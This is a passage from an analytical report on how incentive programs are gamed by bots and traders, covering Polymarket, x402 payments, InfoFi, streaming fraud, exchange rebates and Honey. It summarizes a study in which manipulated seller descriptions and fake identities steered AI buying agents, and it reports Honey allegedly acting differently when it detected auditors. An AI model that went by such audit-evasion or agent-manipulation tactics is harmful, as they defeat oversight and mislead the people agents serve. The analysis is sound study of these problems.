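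Some of the data for a proper test is already public. Polymarket publishes each market's daily reward, its start and end dates, and the maximum qualifying distance from the midpoint. Dune's *polymarket_polygon.market_trades* lists completed trades with traders' addresses, and Shen and colleagues released the materials needed to reproduce their measurements. The main gap is a record of which account posted each quote, including quotes that never traded, which Polymarket would have to provide.

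With those records, researchers could follow the same market-making bots as a reward started or ended, and compare them with bots in similar markets where nothing changed. If the hypothesis is right, the bots should quote closer to the midpoint or stay in the market longer while the reward is available. Attackers should also cancel more trades per hour that those bots quote, and the operators' total income, including rewards, should be lower than it would have been without the program.

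Polymarket offered $1 million in August 2026, and the amounts differed widely between markets. Five-minute markets had up to $300,000 for bitcoin, $50,000 for ether and $25,000 for dogecoin. These differences could help show how payments affect quotes, but the end of the program gives a cleaner comparison than the start. When the payments began, those markets also switched from settling on a single price to settling on an average over time, so either change could have caused a change in quotes.

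By August, however, deliberate cancellations had become much rarer. A test from that month could show whether the reward influenced the bots, but there might be too few attacks to show whether anyone profited as a result. Reward changes between January and April 2026 would be more useful for studying profits.

### Polymarket's fixes

Traders complained publicly before the study appeared. In *Polymarket Traders Allege Settlement Exploit Targeting Liquidity Providers*, the journalist van Haaster reported that the odds in one market had jumped from about 0.6% to nearly 30%, which some traders blamed on failed matches. Polymarket had posted a notice about a "technical exploit" but had not yet formally explained it.

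On April 28, 2026, Polymarket introduced a new version of its exchange that removed one method of canceling matched orders. The other methods still worked, and attackers switched to them. The new version had 862,423 failed settlements in its first week, compared with 1,090,017 in the old version's last eight and a half months.

The second fix worked much better. On May 4 Polymarket introduced deposit wallets, which stop users from moving money or withdrawing permissions before a trade settles. The daily failure rate fell from about 8% to 0.3% within two days. From then until mid-August it averaged 0.04% and never rose above 0.25%.

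BlockBeats' *Polymarket* (2026) relayed the company's statement on May 10 that it had also banned several groups of accounts created before the new wallets. Bans alone would have achieved little, since nearly two thirds of the addresses linked to cancellations appeared in only one failed settlement. The day before the announcement, 13 older wallets that had been idle since early May caused 4,498 failures.

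Older wallets may still be a weak point. According to Polymarket's *Deposit Wallets*, as of July 2026 the new wallets are for new users of its programming interface, and existing users can keep their old ones. The study doesn't report how many of the remaining failures came from older wallets, or how many were deliberate.

Polymarket still reports trades before they settle, which is the more fundamental problem. Shen and colleagues recommend that Polymarket set aside a trader's money as soon as the trader posts an order, and move settlement to a faster blockchain. They advise bot operators to treat a reported trade as provisional until it settles. This would keep an arbitrage bot from making further trades based on one that never settles, but the bot would miss some real opportunities while it waited.

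Other platforms have the same problem. The researchers found 167 independent copies of Polymarket's exchange design, together holding at least $23 million, and confirmed ghost fills on four of them. On one of these four, 17.1% of settlements failed on its worst day. The study suggests that these platforms have escaped attacks as large as those on Polymarket because they have less trading and smaller rewards to exploit.

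### Timber Hill's robot

Traders exploited a market-making bot long before Polymarket existed, without any reward program involved. Timber Hill, a subsidiary of the US broker Interactive Brokers, ran a trading robot on the Oslo stock exchange. *HR-2012-00919-A* (Norges Høyesterett, 2012), a judgment of Norway's Supreme Court, describes how two day traders who did not know each other separately worked out the robot's pricing rule in 2007 and 2008.

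The bot offered to buy and sell thinly traded shares and made money from the spread between its buying and selling prices. It raised both prices after someone bought shares from it and lowered them after someone sold to it. The flaw was that it did this no matter how few shares had changed hands.

Suppose a bot buys at 99 kroner, sells at 101, and raises both prices by 1 krone after each purchase from it and lowers them by 1 krone after each sale to it. A trader buys 1,000 shares at 101, then makes four purchases of 10 shares each. The bot now offers to buy at 104. If it will take 1,000 shares at that price, the trader makes 3,000 kroner on the large block and loses about 20 kroner on the small ones. A bot that adjusted its prices according to trade size would barely have moved them after the small purchases.

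The two traders made a combined 399,442 kroner (about $70,000) before commissions in 72 such episodes. Their trades were real, and they sometimes lost money. Other people trading the same shares could have interfered, so the method worked only in thinly traded stocks and usually took just a few minutes.

A court in Oslo convicted both men of market manipulation in 2010. It gave them suspended sentences of 120 and 90 days and confiscated part of their gains. An appeals court acquitted them a year later, and on May 2, 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals by three votes to two.

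All five judges agreed that the trades met the legal definition of manipulation because they sent misleading signals and produced artificial prices. The majority acquitted the traders, with some doubt, because it thought the law was not meant to punish such conduct. In its English summary, the Supreme Court of Norway (2012) wrote that the traders "did not in effect manipulate, but reacted to an inefficiency in the market". The majority noted that market experts regarded the practice as generally accepted, that the traders had acted openly and that they had done little harm to the wider market. It also reasoned that a firm might knowingly accept losses from an imperfect robot because a better one would cost more.

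The dissenting judges replied that a person who traded this way would soon notice the losses and stop, whereas the robot went on for months. They thought the traders should have reported the flaw to the regulator instead of profiting from it. They also pointed out that the price swings had affected derivatives sold by the bank DnB, so others besides Timber Hill may have been harmed.

The majority's reasoning would be harder to apply to the cancellations at Polymarket, because the Norwegian traders paid for every share they bought and bore their losses, while the people who canceled at Polymarket did it to avoid theirs.

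## Programs that pay for activity

Polymarket ended up rewarding some orders that nobody could trade against, and other programs share this weakness. They pay for actions a computer can count, such as payments, posts or song plays, but their operators want customers, readers or listeners. Software can generate those actions cheaply without bringing in any of these people.

### How software pays for a web page

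The x402 protocol is named after a long-unused web status code, 402 "Payment Required". When a program requests a paid page or data feed, the seller responds with this code and a price. The program signs an authorization to transfer that amount, usually in the dollar-pegged stablecoin USDC. An intermediary called a facilitator submits the authorization to a blockchain and pays the transaction fee.

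People in the industry cite the number of completed payments as evidence that AI agents have begun to buy things from each other. Public sites such as x402scan rank services by that number, and promoters of several crypto tokens point to x402 traffic as a reason to buy those tokens. A service can therefore gain by raising its payment count.

In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Shengchen Ling and three colleagues counted 136.7 million payments, worth $44.1 million, on the blockchain Base from September 17, 2025, to June 23, 2026.

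Even counting x402 payments requires a judgment about which transfers to include. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that an x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as any other USDC transfer authorized by this kind of signature, so counting all such transfers gives only an upper limit. Ling and colleagues included only transfers relayed by one of 30 known facilitators. This filter barely changed the number of payments, which was 140.3 million without it, but it cut their total value from $772 million to $44.1 million.

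The payment count is easy to inflate because the facilitators cover the blockchain fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that anyone could reproduce all 136.7 million payments for about $355,583 in fees, roughly a quarter of a cent each, which the facilitators would pay. A second estimate, from a larger sample of receipts, was $142,996.

### Whether the money leaves

The usual signs of fake trading are little help here because genuine agents also work around the clock and pay the same tiny amount thousands of times. A company that manages wallets for its customers' agents may fund them all from one account, just as someone faking sales would. Ling and colleagues therefore looked mainly at whether the money ended up with anyone outside the payer's control.

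Suppose an operator puts $50 into each of ten wallets, which pay the operator's own shop one cent at a time. After 50,000 payments the shop has $500, and it sends the money back to the wallets. Ten rounds of this produce half a million payments totaling $5,000, and the operator still has the original $500.

Ling and colleagues classify payments like these as fictitious, along with payments from a wallet to itself. If the shop had passed even a little of the money to an outsider, they would have classified the payments as internal. They grouped wallets together if they shared a funder who funded almost nobody else, or if their addresses had the same improbable ending. They classify payments to anyone outside the payer's group, and payments from wallets in no group, as unattributed.

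| Category | Share of payments | Share of money |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | 21.20% | 54.08% |
| Internal to a linked group | 63.78% | 16.82% |
| Unattributed | 15.02% | 29.09% |

Most of the fictitious payments came from three wallets, which paid themselves 27.1 million times in November 2025 and then stopped within two seconds of each other.

The largest internal group centers on an account that lnpay, a payment service, advertises as its own. One funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. The wallets made 31.6 million payments to the account, totaling $415,765, and 98.34% of that money went back to the funder. The remaining $6,917 comes to about a fiftieth of a cent per payment.

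This pattern does not prove fraud, because a company that holds wallets for many customers could produce it by recording their purchases as transfers among accounts it controls. Ling and colleagues compare such transfers to entries in a card processor's internal ledger, which may reflect real business but would not count as sales by independent merchants. They make no claim about any operator's intentions. Some of the groups may also be wrong, since the only evidence for them is a shared funder. Excluding these groups lowers the combined fictitious and internal share from 84.98% to 72.38%.

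The amount of genuine trade is much harder to establish. Payers with no known link to the seller demonstrably spent only $187,861 on services in the public catalog run by Coinbase, a crypto company. The genuine total could be as high as $20.3 million if all the internal and unattributed payments reflect real purchases. The catalog's size is also a poor guide to genuine trade, because its 25,163 listings on Base lead to only 811 recipients, of whom 249 ever earned $10 or more.

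### What moved the count

The number of payers fell from 175,234 in October 2025 to 46,791 in December, while the average payer went from 23 payments a month to 920. If customers had driven the growth in payments, the number of payers should have risen too.

Daily payments through x402 first jumped in late October, rising by about 1.46 million after the launch of a crypto token called PING. Anyone who paid through x402 received newly created tokens in return. The biggest jump came in November, when the three wallets began paying themselves.

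The largest lasting drop, about 684,000 payments a day, began on January 1, 2026. That day Coinbase, which had relayed 64% of all the payments, started charging a fee for each one. Ling and colleagues caution that several large groups also shut down that month and that they can't separate the two effects. But even a small fee matters to someone sending payments to themselves. At a tenth of a cent per payment, the three wallets' November campaign would have cost about $27,000 instead of nothing.

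PING is a fairly clear case of a reward changing behavior. The evidence is weaker for the rankings, because the study does not show that the wallets that paid themselves benefited from a ranking or a token price. The self-payments may have been software tests or had another purpose.

The facilitators bore the most visible cost, while the wallet operators mostly got their money back. By the $355,583 estimate, operators whom Ling and colleagues could name used $240,943 worth of free transactions, which were subsidized to attract real customers. Honest services may also have lost places in the rankings, and investors may have overestimated demand, but the study does not measure either effect.

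### Paying people to post on X

Many crypto projects used to pay users of X for attention. According to Social Media Today, people could earn tokens and other perks by spreading a project's messages. The business became known as InfoFi, short for "information finance". One of the best-known programs was Yaps, run by the company Kaito, which also ranked posters on leaderboards.

On January 15, 2026, X revoked API access for the apps that ran these programs. The Block's *Kaito token plummets after X revises API policies* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, X's head of product, who blamed InfoFi for a "tremendous amount of AI slop & reply spam". Bier said the site should improve "once the bots realize they're not getting paid anymore". Kaito's token was down 14.5% when the article appeared.

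Kaito closed Yaps the same day. Its founder, Yu Hu, said the company had spent a year trying stricter eligibility rules, higher leaderboard thresholds and filters, but low-quality posts had largely persisted. Hu partly blamed changes to X's algorithm and rival programs with looser standards. The second explanation is plausible because a bot that Kaito rejected could keep posting for another program that would still pay it.

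Cookie DAO's Snaps also closed, according to OECD's *X Bans AI-Driven InfoFi Apps After Spam Crisis, Causing Crypto Token Crash* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. Unchained's *X Bans Incentivized Posting Apps, Prompting Shakeup in Crypto Engagement Platforms* reports that another company, Xeet, stopped all its campaigns. Kaito's replacement for Yaps lets brands choose which creators to work with, so an account can't join just by posting a lot.

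The best-known figure for automated posting predates the ban. According to Coinspeaker's *X Bans InfoFi Apps as Kaito Sunsets Yaps, Pivots to Creator Platform*, Ki Young Ju, who runs the data firm CryptoQuant, said bots made 7.75 million posts about crypto on January 9, up 1,224%. His firm attributed the increase to InfoFi.

InfoFi payments may not explain the whole surge. Shortly before the ban, Bier attributed a flood of replies to a false rumor among crypto users that replying to hundreds of posts a day would help more people see their own. If Bier was right, some accounts were replying for a reward that did not exist.

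No comparable count from after the ban appears to be public, so the ban's effect on bots is unknown. The Defiant's *It's Not Just Crypto Twitter That's Dead* reports that the analytics firm Santiment saw mentions of cryptocurrency fall across social media in early 2026. But Santiment's figures cover people as well as bots, and the firm took the decline as a sign that small investors were leaving the market after bitcoin's peak in October.

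### What paid posts are like

Better evidence about how payment changes posts comes from Farcaster, a smaller social network where users can earn several crypto tokens, including DEGEN and MOXIE. *Beyond Single-Tokenomics* (2025) found that each DEGEN reward was associated with about 13 more posts a week, and each MOXIE reward with about 57 more replies. Neither was associated with better posts, as measured by likes and re-posts.

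Farcaster's official USDC rewards, by contrast, did not change how often people posted, but the study suggests that they encouraged posts that attract quick likes over posts that people want to share. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model would predict this, since likes are easier to get than careful readers. However, likes and re-posts are rough measures of quality, and bots can also produce them.

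*The Monetisation of Toxicity* (Bertaglia, Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2024) examined controversial YouTube videos and found that toxic comments were associated with more engagement but less monetization. This is only a correlation, and some creators monetized extensively despite high toxicity. Still, an agent trained to maximize income might behave differently from one trained to maximize comments.

Platforms can also pay people to oppose bad posts. On May 7, 2025, the Chinese social network Weibo began a program for users who write notes correcting other people's posts. *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (2026) includes a translation of the announcement. If a post contains false or harmful information and has earned money, Weibo may transfer that money to the note's author. A note writer who cares only about income would therefore look for the false or harmful posts that earned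 the most and ignore those that earned nothing.

In InfoFi programs, projects paid for enthusiastic posts and often got spam. If a project divided a fixed reward among posters, bots also reduced what honest posters earned. X wasn't paying for the posts, but it and its readers had to put up with the spam, so X had a strong reason to end the programs. The companies that ran them had less reason to look closely at who was posting.

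*Quest Love* (2025), a study of blockchain loyalty programs that reward users for completing tasks, describes why a company might avoid checking for bots. Many of the teams running these programs suspect that bots complete a large share of the tasks, but the bots make the program look popular. Admitting this may upset investors and partners, and if a team quietly removes the bots, the program will appear to have lost most of its users. The paper relies on conversations and social media posts, so it doesn't establish how common the problem is. These pressures may help explain why so few companies publish figures on bot activity.

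### Bots that listen to music

Music streaming services generally set aside a percentage of their revenue for royalties and divide it according to how often people play each song. An artist receives

royalty pool × (the artist's streams ÷ all streams).

Suppose the pool is $1,000 and listeners play songs 200,000 times, with 20,000 of those plays going to one artist. The artist receives $100. If someone uses bots to add 50,000 plays of their own songs, the artist's share falls to $80 and the bots' owner collects $200. If the bots' subscriptions add $20 to the pool, the artist still gets only $81.60.

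Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, used this method for years. The US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), quotes an October 2017 email in which Smith calculated his income. He had 1,040 bot accounts that could each play about 636 songs a day. At half a cent a play, they would bring in $3,307 a day, or $1.2 million a year.

By that calculation, each account would earn about $95 a month, far more than an ordinary subscription costs. Smith reduced the cost further by buying family plans. The bots were simple scripts that played songs continuously in web browsers. Like a trading bot with fixed settings, they needed no information about the reward.

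The streaming services were more likely to notice a billion plays of one song than a billion plays spread over tens of thousands of songs, so Smith needed a huge catalog. "We need to get a TON of songs fast", Smith wrote in December 2018. An AI music company agreed to supply between 1,000 and 10,000 songs a month for the greater of $2,000 or 15% of the songs' streaming revenue. Smith gave the songs and their supposed artists random names such as "Zygotic Washstands" and "Calm Baseball".

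The scheme used AI to make the songs and much older kinds of software to stream them. According to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026), the bots produced 80.9 million streams in one month of 2023, about four times the monthly total Smith had projected in 2017.

The scheme lasted until 2024, although a distributor had warned Smith about suspicious streams in March 2018 and planned to remove the music that October. A streaming service also concluded in 2019 that the streams were suspicious. Smith denied the accusations each time. On March 19, 2026, he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and on October 6 a federal judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). The indictment had alleged proceeds of more than $10 million. Smith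 agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64 as part of his plea, according to Help Net Security's *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*.

Cooke (2026), in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, reports that prosecutors and industry groups disputed the defense's argument that the fraud had not really affected any artists or songwriters. Each musician probably lost very little, because the royalty pools are large and many people share them. But the services had to pay out the same percentage of revenue whether the listeners were real or not, so most of the $8 million came from other musicians. A streaming service loses less from this kind of farming than the artists do, so it has less reason to stop it.

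### AI uploads at Deezer

The French streaming service Deezer publishes the most detailed figures on AI-generated uploads. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. It received about 10,000 a day in January 2025, according to Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026).

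Those tracks account for only 1% to 3% of listening. Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of these tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, so fraudulent plays of AI music would be at most about 2.6% of all streams. The company excludes the fraudulent streams it detects from royalty payments and keeps all AI tracks out of its recommendations.

Deezer's figures do not fully support its conclusion that fraud is the main purpose of uploading AI music. Most AI tracks on the service are never played, and a track with no plays earns nothing. Some uploaders may be building up a stock of songs, as Smith did, but others may be hobbyists with no audience. A large share of fraudulent streams could also come from a small number of people with many bots.

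The fraud figure is hard to check because Deezer does not explain in these announcements how it identifies a fraudulent stream. Background notes to the April announcement give a different maximum, 70%. The company also sells its tool for detecting AI music, so it benefits if other companies take the problem seriously. It says the tool misses about two AI tracks in 1,000 and wrongly flags fewer than one human track in 10,000, but those rates do not measure how accurately Deezer identifies fraudulent streams.

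Better and easier-to-use AI music tools could also explain the growth in uploads, so the growth alone doesn't show that royalties caused it. Smith's emails are much stronger evidence for the role of royalties. In them, he worked out the income from bots that were already running, and later looked for a huge number of songs so that the bots could keep earning it undetected.

Fraudsters pay for subscriptions and earn nothing from the fraudulent streams Deezer catches, but the ones it misses take royalties from other musicians. Deezer's defenses also affect people who commit no fraud. On a day with 90,000 human-made uploads, Deezer would wrongly flag up to nine of them at its stated error rate and remove those tracks from its recommendations. People who make AI music for real listeners also lose recommendations, even if they have never used a bot.

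### Turning a payout-seeking agent against its operator

In these cases, the operators collected the money. Neither Ling and colleagues nor the prosecutors in Smith's case describe an outsider who predicted what a payout-seeking account would do and profited at its operator's expense. The reports on X's ban are about the spam that bots produced, not about anyone tricking the bots. The AI music company made money from Smith's bots, but under an agreement that also benefited Smith.

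Farming may leave less room for this kind of exploitation than market making does. A bot that streams its owner's songs or a wallet that pays itself has no counterparty. An outsider can exploit only an agent that responds to other people, such as one that buys from strangers or replies to whatever is popular.

*Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) tested ways to influence which seller a buying agent picks. It measured a selection bias of up to 71.8% when a seller manipulated its own description and 60.2% when an attacker added five fake identities to the choices. The results show that an outsider can redirect an agent's spending, but not that an incentive program makes this easier, because these agents were not pursuing a reward.

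Weibo's program gives an outsider a more direct way to profit from a posting bot. Suppose a bot repeats popular rumors because they earn money. Someone who notices the pattern can wait until a false post has earned a good sum, write a correction and receive the bot's earnings. The program is meant to reward people for correcting falsehoods, but the same person could also start the rumor, wait for the bot to repeat it and collect the money for correcting it.

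## Enforcement cases, lawsuits and rewritten program rules

In early 2021 two American traders collected exchange rebates by trading options with themselves and left other firms to pay the take fees. Unlike Michael Smith's music-bot scheme, theirs depended on predicting what other firms' order-routing software would do.

### One broker for the rebate, another for the fee

The SEC (2021) filed a complaint against Suyun Gu, who had worked briefly as a developer of trading systems, and a friend, Yong Lee. According to the complaint, the scheme needed accounts at two kinds of broker. One kind passed exchange fees and rebates on to customers. The other sent customers' orders to wholesalers, which paid the take fee themselves if they forwarded an order to an exchange. *SEC uncovers alleged $1 million meme stock fraud scheme* (Baker and Robinson, 2021) identifies Robinhood as a broker of the second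 kind.

Gu would offer put options (the right to sell shares at a set price) through the first broker and buy them through the second a few seconds later. The exchange that handled most of these trades charged takers 50 cents a contract and paid makers 53 cents at its highest volume tier. The first broker kept 10 cents of the rebate.

| Party | Result per contract, before commissions |
|---|---|
| Wholesaler that forwarded the second order | −50 cents |
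| Exchange | −3 cents |
| First broker | +10 cents |
| Gu | +43 cents |

Gu then reversed the trade and collected a second rebate. On March 4, 2021, Gu sold 500 contracts and bought them back within 35 seconds, earning $430 in rebates. At the exchange's rates, the take fees came to $500.

The SEC alleged that Gu made roughly 11,430 of these trades over about two months and received at least $1.37 million in rebates, or $668,671 after commissions and fees. Lee made about 2,360 trades and kept $51,334.

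Gu and Lee chose puts on "meme stocks" such as GameStop, with strike prices so far below the market price that few other people wanted them. Gu expected that wholesalers wouldn't want them either and would forward the orders to an exchange. This fits the definition of exploitation, because Gu profited from predictable routing at the wholesalers' expense. But the rebate changed Gu's behavior, not the wholesalers'. The software it steered was at the first broker, where Gu and Lee had switched on a setting that sent their orders to whichever exchange paid the highest rebate.

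The SEC (2021) also alleged that the false volume induced other traders to buy or sell options that normally traded very little. That is plausible, since an actively traded contract looks easy to resell, but the SEC's announcement gives no figure for their losses.

Brokers froze both traders' accounts on March 4. Lee stopped, but Gu moved to other brokers and borrowed accounts from a relative and two acquaintances, using virtual servers to make the accounts appear to be on different computers. Lee settled without admitting or denying the allegations, returned the $51,334 with interest and paid a $25,000 penalty. The SEC won its case against Gu without a trial on September 6, 2024 (Perera, 2024, *SEC Wins Suit Against Trader Who Reaped 'Maker-Taker' Fees*). Investment Executive reports that the court later ordered Gu to pay $1.3 million, made up of $621,000 in gains, an equal penalty and interest.

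### Old code on one server

A firm can also lose money just by changing its software to join a new program. On August 1, 2012, the New York Stock Exchange opened its Retail Liquidity Program, which let market makers offer small investors slightly better prices than the public quotes. Knight Capital, a large trading firm, had updated its order router so its customers could take part.

According to the SEC's October 2013 order against Knight, a technician had failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. The new code reused a switch that had once activated a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using years earlier but never deleted. When orders for the new program reached the server without the new code, the switch activated Power Peg. Power Peg originally stopped sending orders once it had filled the customer's request, but a later change to the router had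 disconnected the counter it relied on, so it kept sending them.

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight's staff made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg there too. The firm lost more than $460 million and later paid a $12 million penalty.

Some of the people who traded with the router must have gained, but nobody had set out to exploit it. The exchange's program did not cause the fault, since a similar mistake could have happened in any update. But a firm that takes part in many programs whose terms change has to update its software often.

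### A coupon finder that stores pay

Honey is a free browser extension that looks for coupon codes when a shopper reaches a store's checkout page. PayPal bought it for $4 billion in 2020 and earns commissions from stores when shoppers use it. Shoppers and online creators have sued over different practices that those commissions allegedly led Honey to adopt.

Shoppers in the United Kingdom allege that Honey promised them the best discount codes but left out good ones by letting its partner stores decide which codes to include (Black, 2026, *Orrick Secures Dismissal of Class Action Against PayPal Over Subsidiary's Marketing Claims*). If a store approved a 10% code while a 20% code was available elsewhere, a shopper who trusted Honey with a $100 purchase would pay $90 instead of $80. The shopper would lose $10 while the store and PayPal gained, much as in Riedl and Desai's shopping agent example.

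Judge P. Casey Pitts dismissed the British users' case on June 15, 2026, without deciding who controlled the codes. Pitts found that the users had received some benefit from their purchases and had sought Honey's commissions without connecting them to their own losses. The users have appealed, according to MediaPost's *PayPal's Honey Users Want Appeals Court To Revive Lawsuit* (2026). A similar American case was still before Pitts in June. Daily Journal's *Attorney prevails against PayPal in first oral argument over browser* (2026) reports that Pitts refused in March to send a consumer class action over Honey to arbitration.

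The creators' case is about who gets paid for a referral. When a shopper follows a YouTuber's link to a store, the link leaves the YouTuber's ID in the shopper's browser. Under "last click attribution", the usual industry rule, the store pays the whole commission to the owner of the most recent ID. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss Second Amended Complaint* (2026), the creators allege that Honey opened a hidden tab when a shopper clicked its pop-up, replacing the creator's ID with its own. They say Honey did this even when it had found no coupon, until at least December 2024.

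An expert for the creators made two test purchases from Dell through the same creator's link. The creator received a commission on the purchase made without Honey and nothing on the one made with it. This is fairly convincing evidence of what Honey did, but it can't establish that commissions were the reason for its design.

Affiliate networks, which handle these commissions, may require an extension to "stand down", or leave the existing ID alone, if someone else has already referred the shopper. The creators also allege that Honey obeyed this rule only when the user appeared to be a tester or auditor. PPC Land's *Honey loses 7,000 merchants as judge lets creator lawsuit proceed* (2026) describes the signs Honey allegedly checked, including the account's age, its cashback points and whether the browser had visited a network's own website. This allegation bears more directly on motive because,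 if it is true, it is hard to see how the checks would have helped shoppers.

PayPal disputes the lawsuits. Its spokesman Josh Criscoe said in a statement quoted by Android Authority that Honey saves shoppers money and "follows industry rules and practices, including last-click attribution". In January 2026 the company said the code behind the stand-down behavior predated its purchase of Honey, appeared to affect less than 0.1% of traffic and no longer had any effect. MegaLag, the YouTuber whose video prompted many of the lawsuits, replies that Honey's developers rebuilt the system in 2021 and could change how many users it affected without updating the extension. PPC Land relies heavily on MegaLag's account.

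PayPal also argues that many sales would never have happened without Honey's coupons. Judge Beth Labson Freeman answered that this might reduce the damages but did not prevent the creators from suing. She had dismissed an earlier complaint in November 2025, partly because it did not show that the creators' contracts entitled them to the commissions. On June 22, 2026, she allowed the revised complaint to proceed. That ruling did not decide whether PayPal did anything wrong. A trial is tentatively scheduled for late 2027, according to the Performance Marketing Association's *Key Takeaways from Honey Browser Lawsuit Dismissal*.

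If the creators are right, Honey's conduct resembles farming, because PayPal collected referral payments for sales that other people had referred. The creators, who were neither Honey's operator nor its customers, would have borne the loss.

The networks' response suggests how hard such rules are to enforce. Rakuten Advertising expelled Honey in January 2026 and had readmitted it by May. As PPC Land points out, networks earn money from the extensions they police. In 2025, Google barred Chrome extensions from claiming commissions without giving the user some benefit. According to MegaLag, Honey then turned on cashback at nearly all its partner stores, at rates of only 0.1% to 1% in most of them.

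### Paying for trades or for waiting orders

A platform's program rules are evidence of the abuses it has met or expects, although platforms rarely explain which abuse led to which rule. Programs that pay for completed trades have to guard against people like Gu, who trade with themselves, and those that pay for waiting orders against orders that nobody can accept, such as those of the Polymarket accounts that collected rewards and made their trades fail.

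Polymarket US's *Incentive Programs* describes a program of the first kind, which the company's American exchange was running in early 2026. Gemini and Polymarket's main exchange run programs of the second kind. Polymarket has combined the two kinds for perpetual futures, which are contracts that follow an asset's price and never expire.

| Program | What earns the reward | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
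| Polymarket US, early 2026 | Waiting orders that trade | At most 10% of the pool per participant, and half of what the participant paid for contracts |
| Polymarket, event contracts | Waiting orders, checked at a random moment each minute | Minimum size, maximum distance from the midpoint, minimum age in some sports markets |
| Gemini, from November 10, 2026 | Waiting orders, checked at a fixed time each minute | An offer on each side, at least 100 contracts each, no more than 10 cents apart |
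| Polymarket, perpetual futures, before November 25, 2026 | Waiting orders, weighted by the maker's recent trades | At least 1% of the past week's maker volume, with no extra credit above 25% |

Polymarket US also limits how much of a participant's trading with any one counterparty counts toward the reward. If a trader spends $10,000 on contracts and their own second account takes the other side of every trade, only $1,000 counts. But if the trader spreads the same trades evenly over ten such accounts, the full $10,000 counts. The cap at half of what the participant paid doesn't make this unprofitable, because someone who holds both sides of a bet gets the money back when it settles, apart from any fees.

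In live sports markets, Polymarket counts an order toward a score only after it has been open for as long as a taker must wait to trade. Without this minimum order age, a bot could post an order, earn a score and withdraw the order before anyone who had seen it could accept it. Polymarket does not apply the rule to crypto and finance markets, where takers also face a short delay, so an order there can still earn a score before a taker who responds to it could trade.

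Gemini's fixed schedule leaves more room for this kind of farming. A bot could post its orders one second before each check and cancel them one second after, earning a full score for two seconds' exposure a minute. Under Polymarket's random checks, the same bot would be on the book for only one check in 30. One advantage of Gemini's method is that anyone with a record of the order book can reproduce the scores. Gemini's rules prohibit quoting without a genuine intent to trade, but it still has to detect the bots that break them. Takers who noticed the bots' timing would also know exactly when to look for their tightest quotes.

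Gemini can adjust how strongly its reward pulls quotes toward the midpoint. Its score for each order is

size ÷ (distance from the midpoint)^k,

where k can be anything from 1 to 3. At k = 2, an order 1 cent away scores four times as much as one 2 cents away, and at k = 3 it scores eight times as much. Gemini also sets a minimum distance of between 0.01 cents and 1 cent, and treats any closer order as if it were that far away. At the 1-cent setting, a maker gains nothing by moving closer than a cent, which removes part of the incentive to take on more adverse selection. Gemini warns makers that they may lose more on trades than they earn in rewards.

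Polymarket's rules for perpetual futures made both kinds of farming harder. They required recent maker volume and excluded trades between accounts that Polymarket knew to be related. They also combined the scores for the two sides with a harmonic mean, so a maker with 100 points on each side scored 100, while one with 190 and 10 scored 19. A separate measure of how often a maker had orders on both sides penalized bots that quoted intermittently. The rules applied to a pool of $75,000 a day. Polymarket announced that it would change the program's fees and rewards on November 25, 2026, but did not attribute the change to abuse.

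### Virtuals tries to measure real demand

Virtuals Protocol, a crypto project that rewards AI agents for their reported revenue, had to revise its rules almost at once. According to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Virtual Protocol completes first epoch of Revenue Incentives for AI* (2026), the first round paid out half a million dollars, and agents made just over $1 million from sales to each other. Some participants tried to manipulate the system, so Virtuals introduced an "Agent Score" to combat spam and farming.

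At that rate, the program paid nearly 50 cents for each dollar of revenue. Anyone earning the average reward could profit by paying themselves a dollar, as long as they lost less than the reward in fees.

The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Virtuals experiences 128% growth in agent transactions as Epoch 2 concludes* (2026) reports about $200,000 in payments for the second round, with 3,421 agents and $2.8 million in revenue. If all that revenue came from the second round, the average reward dropped to about 7 cents per dollar of revenue. For the third round, Virtuals planned to give more weight to revenue from varied buyers and tighten its limits on concentrated spending. Both articles are short secondhand summaries, and the first article's headline puts the payout at $1 million, twice the figure in its text.

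A complaint on Virtuals' code repository suggests why the company cared about varied buyers. In *Add wash trading detection*, the user degenpepe7 divided each agent's number of distinct buyers by its number of sales, and classed results below 0.1 as suspicious and those below 0.03 as wash trading. About 90% of roughly 657 active agents fell into these two groups, and some of the highest earners had thousands of sales to only one or two buyers.

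The ratio is a poor measure of fraud. An honest agent with 20 regular customers who each buy 50 times scores 0.02, which would count as wash trading by the complaint's standard. Someone who makes 100 payments from 30 of their own wallets scores 0.3 and passes as legitimate. The Agent Score may use better information, but any score that rewards agents for having many different buyers gives farmers a reason to create more wallets. Selling to only one or two buyers is still a good reason to investigate an agent, especially if it has made thousands of sales.

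### Testing and evading the safeguards

Pass-through at the second broker would have made Gu's trades unprofitable, because Gu received 43 cents a contract from the first broker and would have paid 50 cents through the second. But if the first broker had passed on the full 53 cents, Gu would still have made 3 cents before commissions, because the exchange paid makers more than it charged takers. In Cimon's model, pass-through also doesn't remove a broker's interest in commissions. A broker could evade a pass-through rule by taking payment in another form, such as a discount on market data. The evidence for this safeguard comes from models and Gu's case, and even the SEC's abandoned pilot would have tested a ban on rebates instead.

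Researchers have tested disclosure more directly, with mixed results. In experiments, a "Sponsored" label made most software agents less likely to choose a product but did little for people using a persuasive chatbot. Brokers' public routing reports helped researchers detect a conflict of interest, but several brokers continued to favor the exchange that paid the most. A company can evade disclosure by leaving out the label. It can also behave differently when it suspects an audit, as Honey allegedly did, so auditors need to look like ordinary customers.

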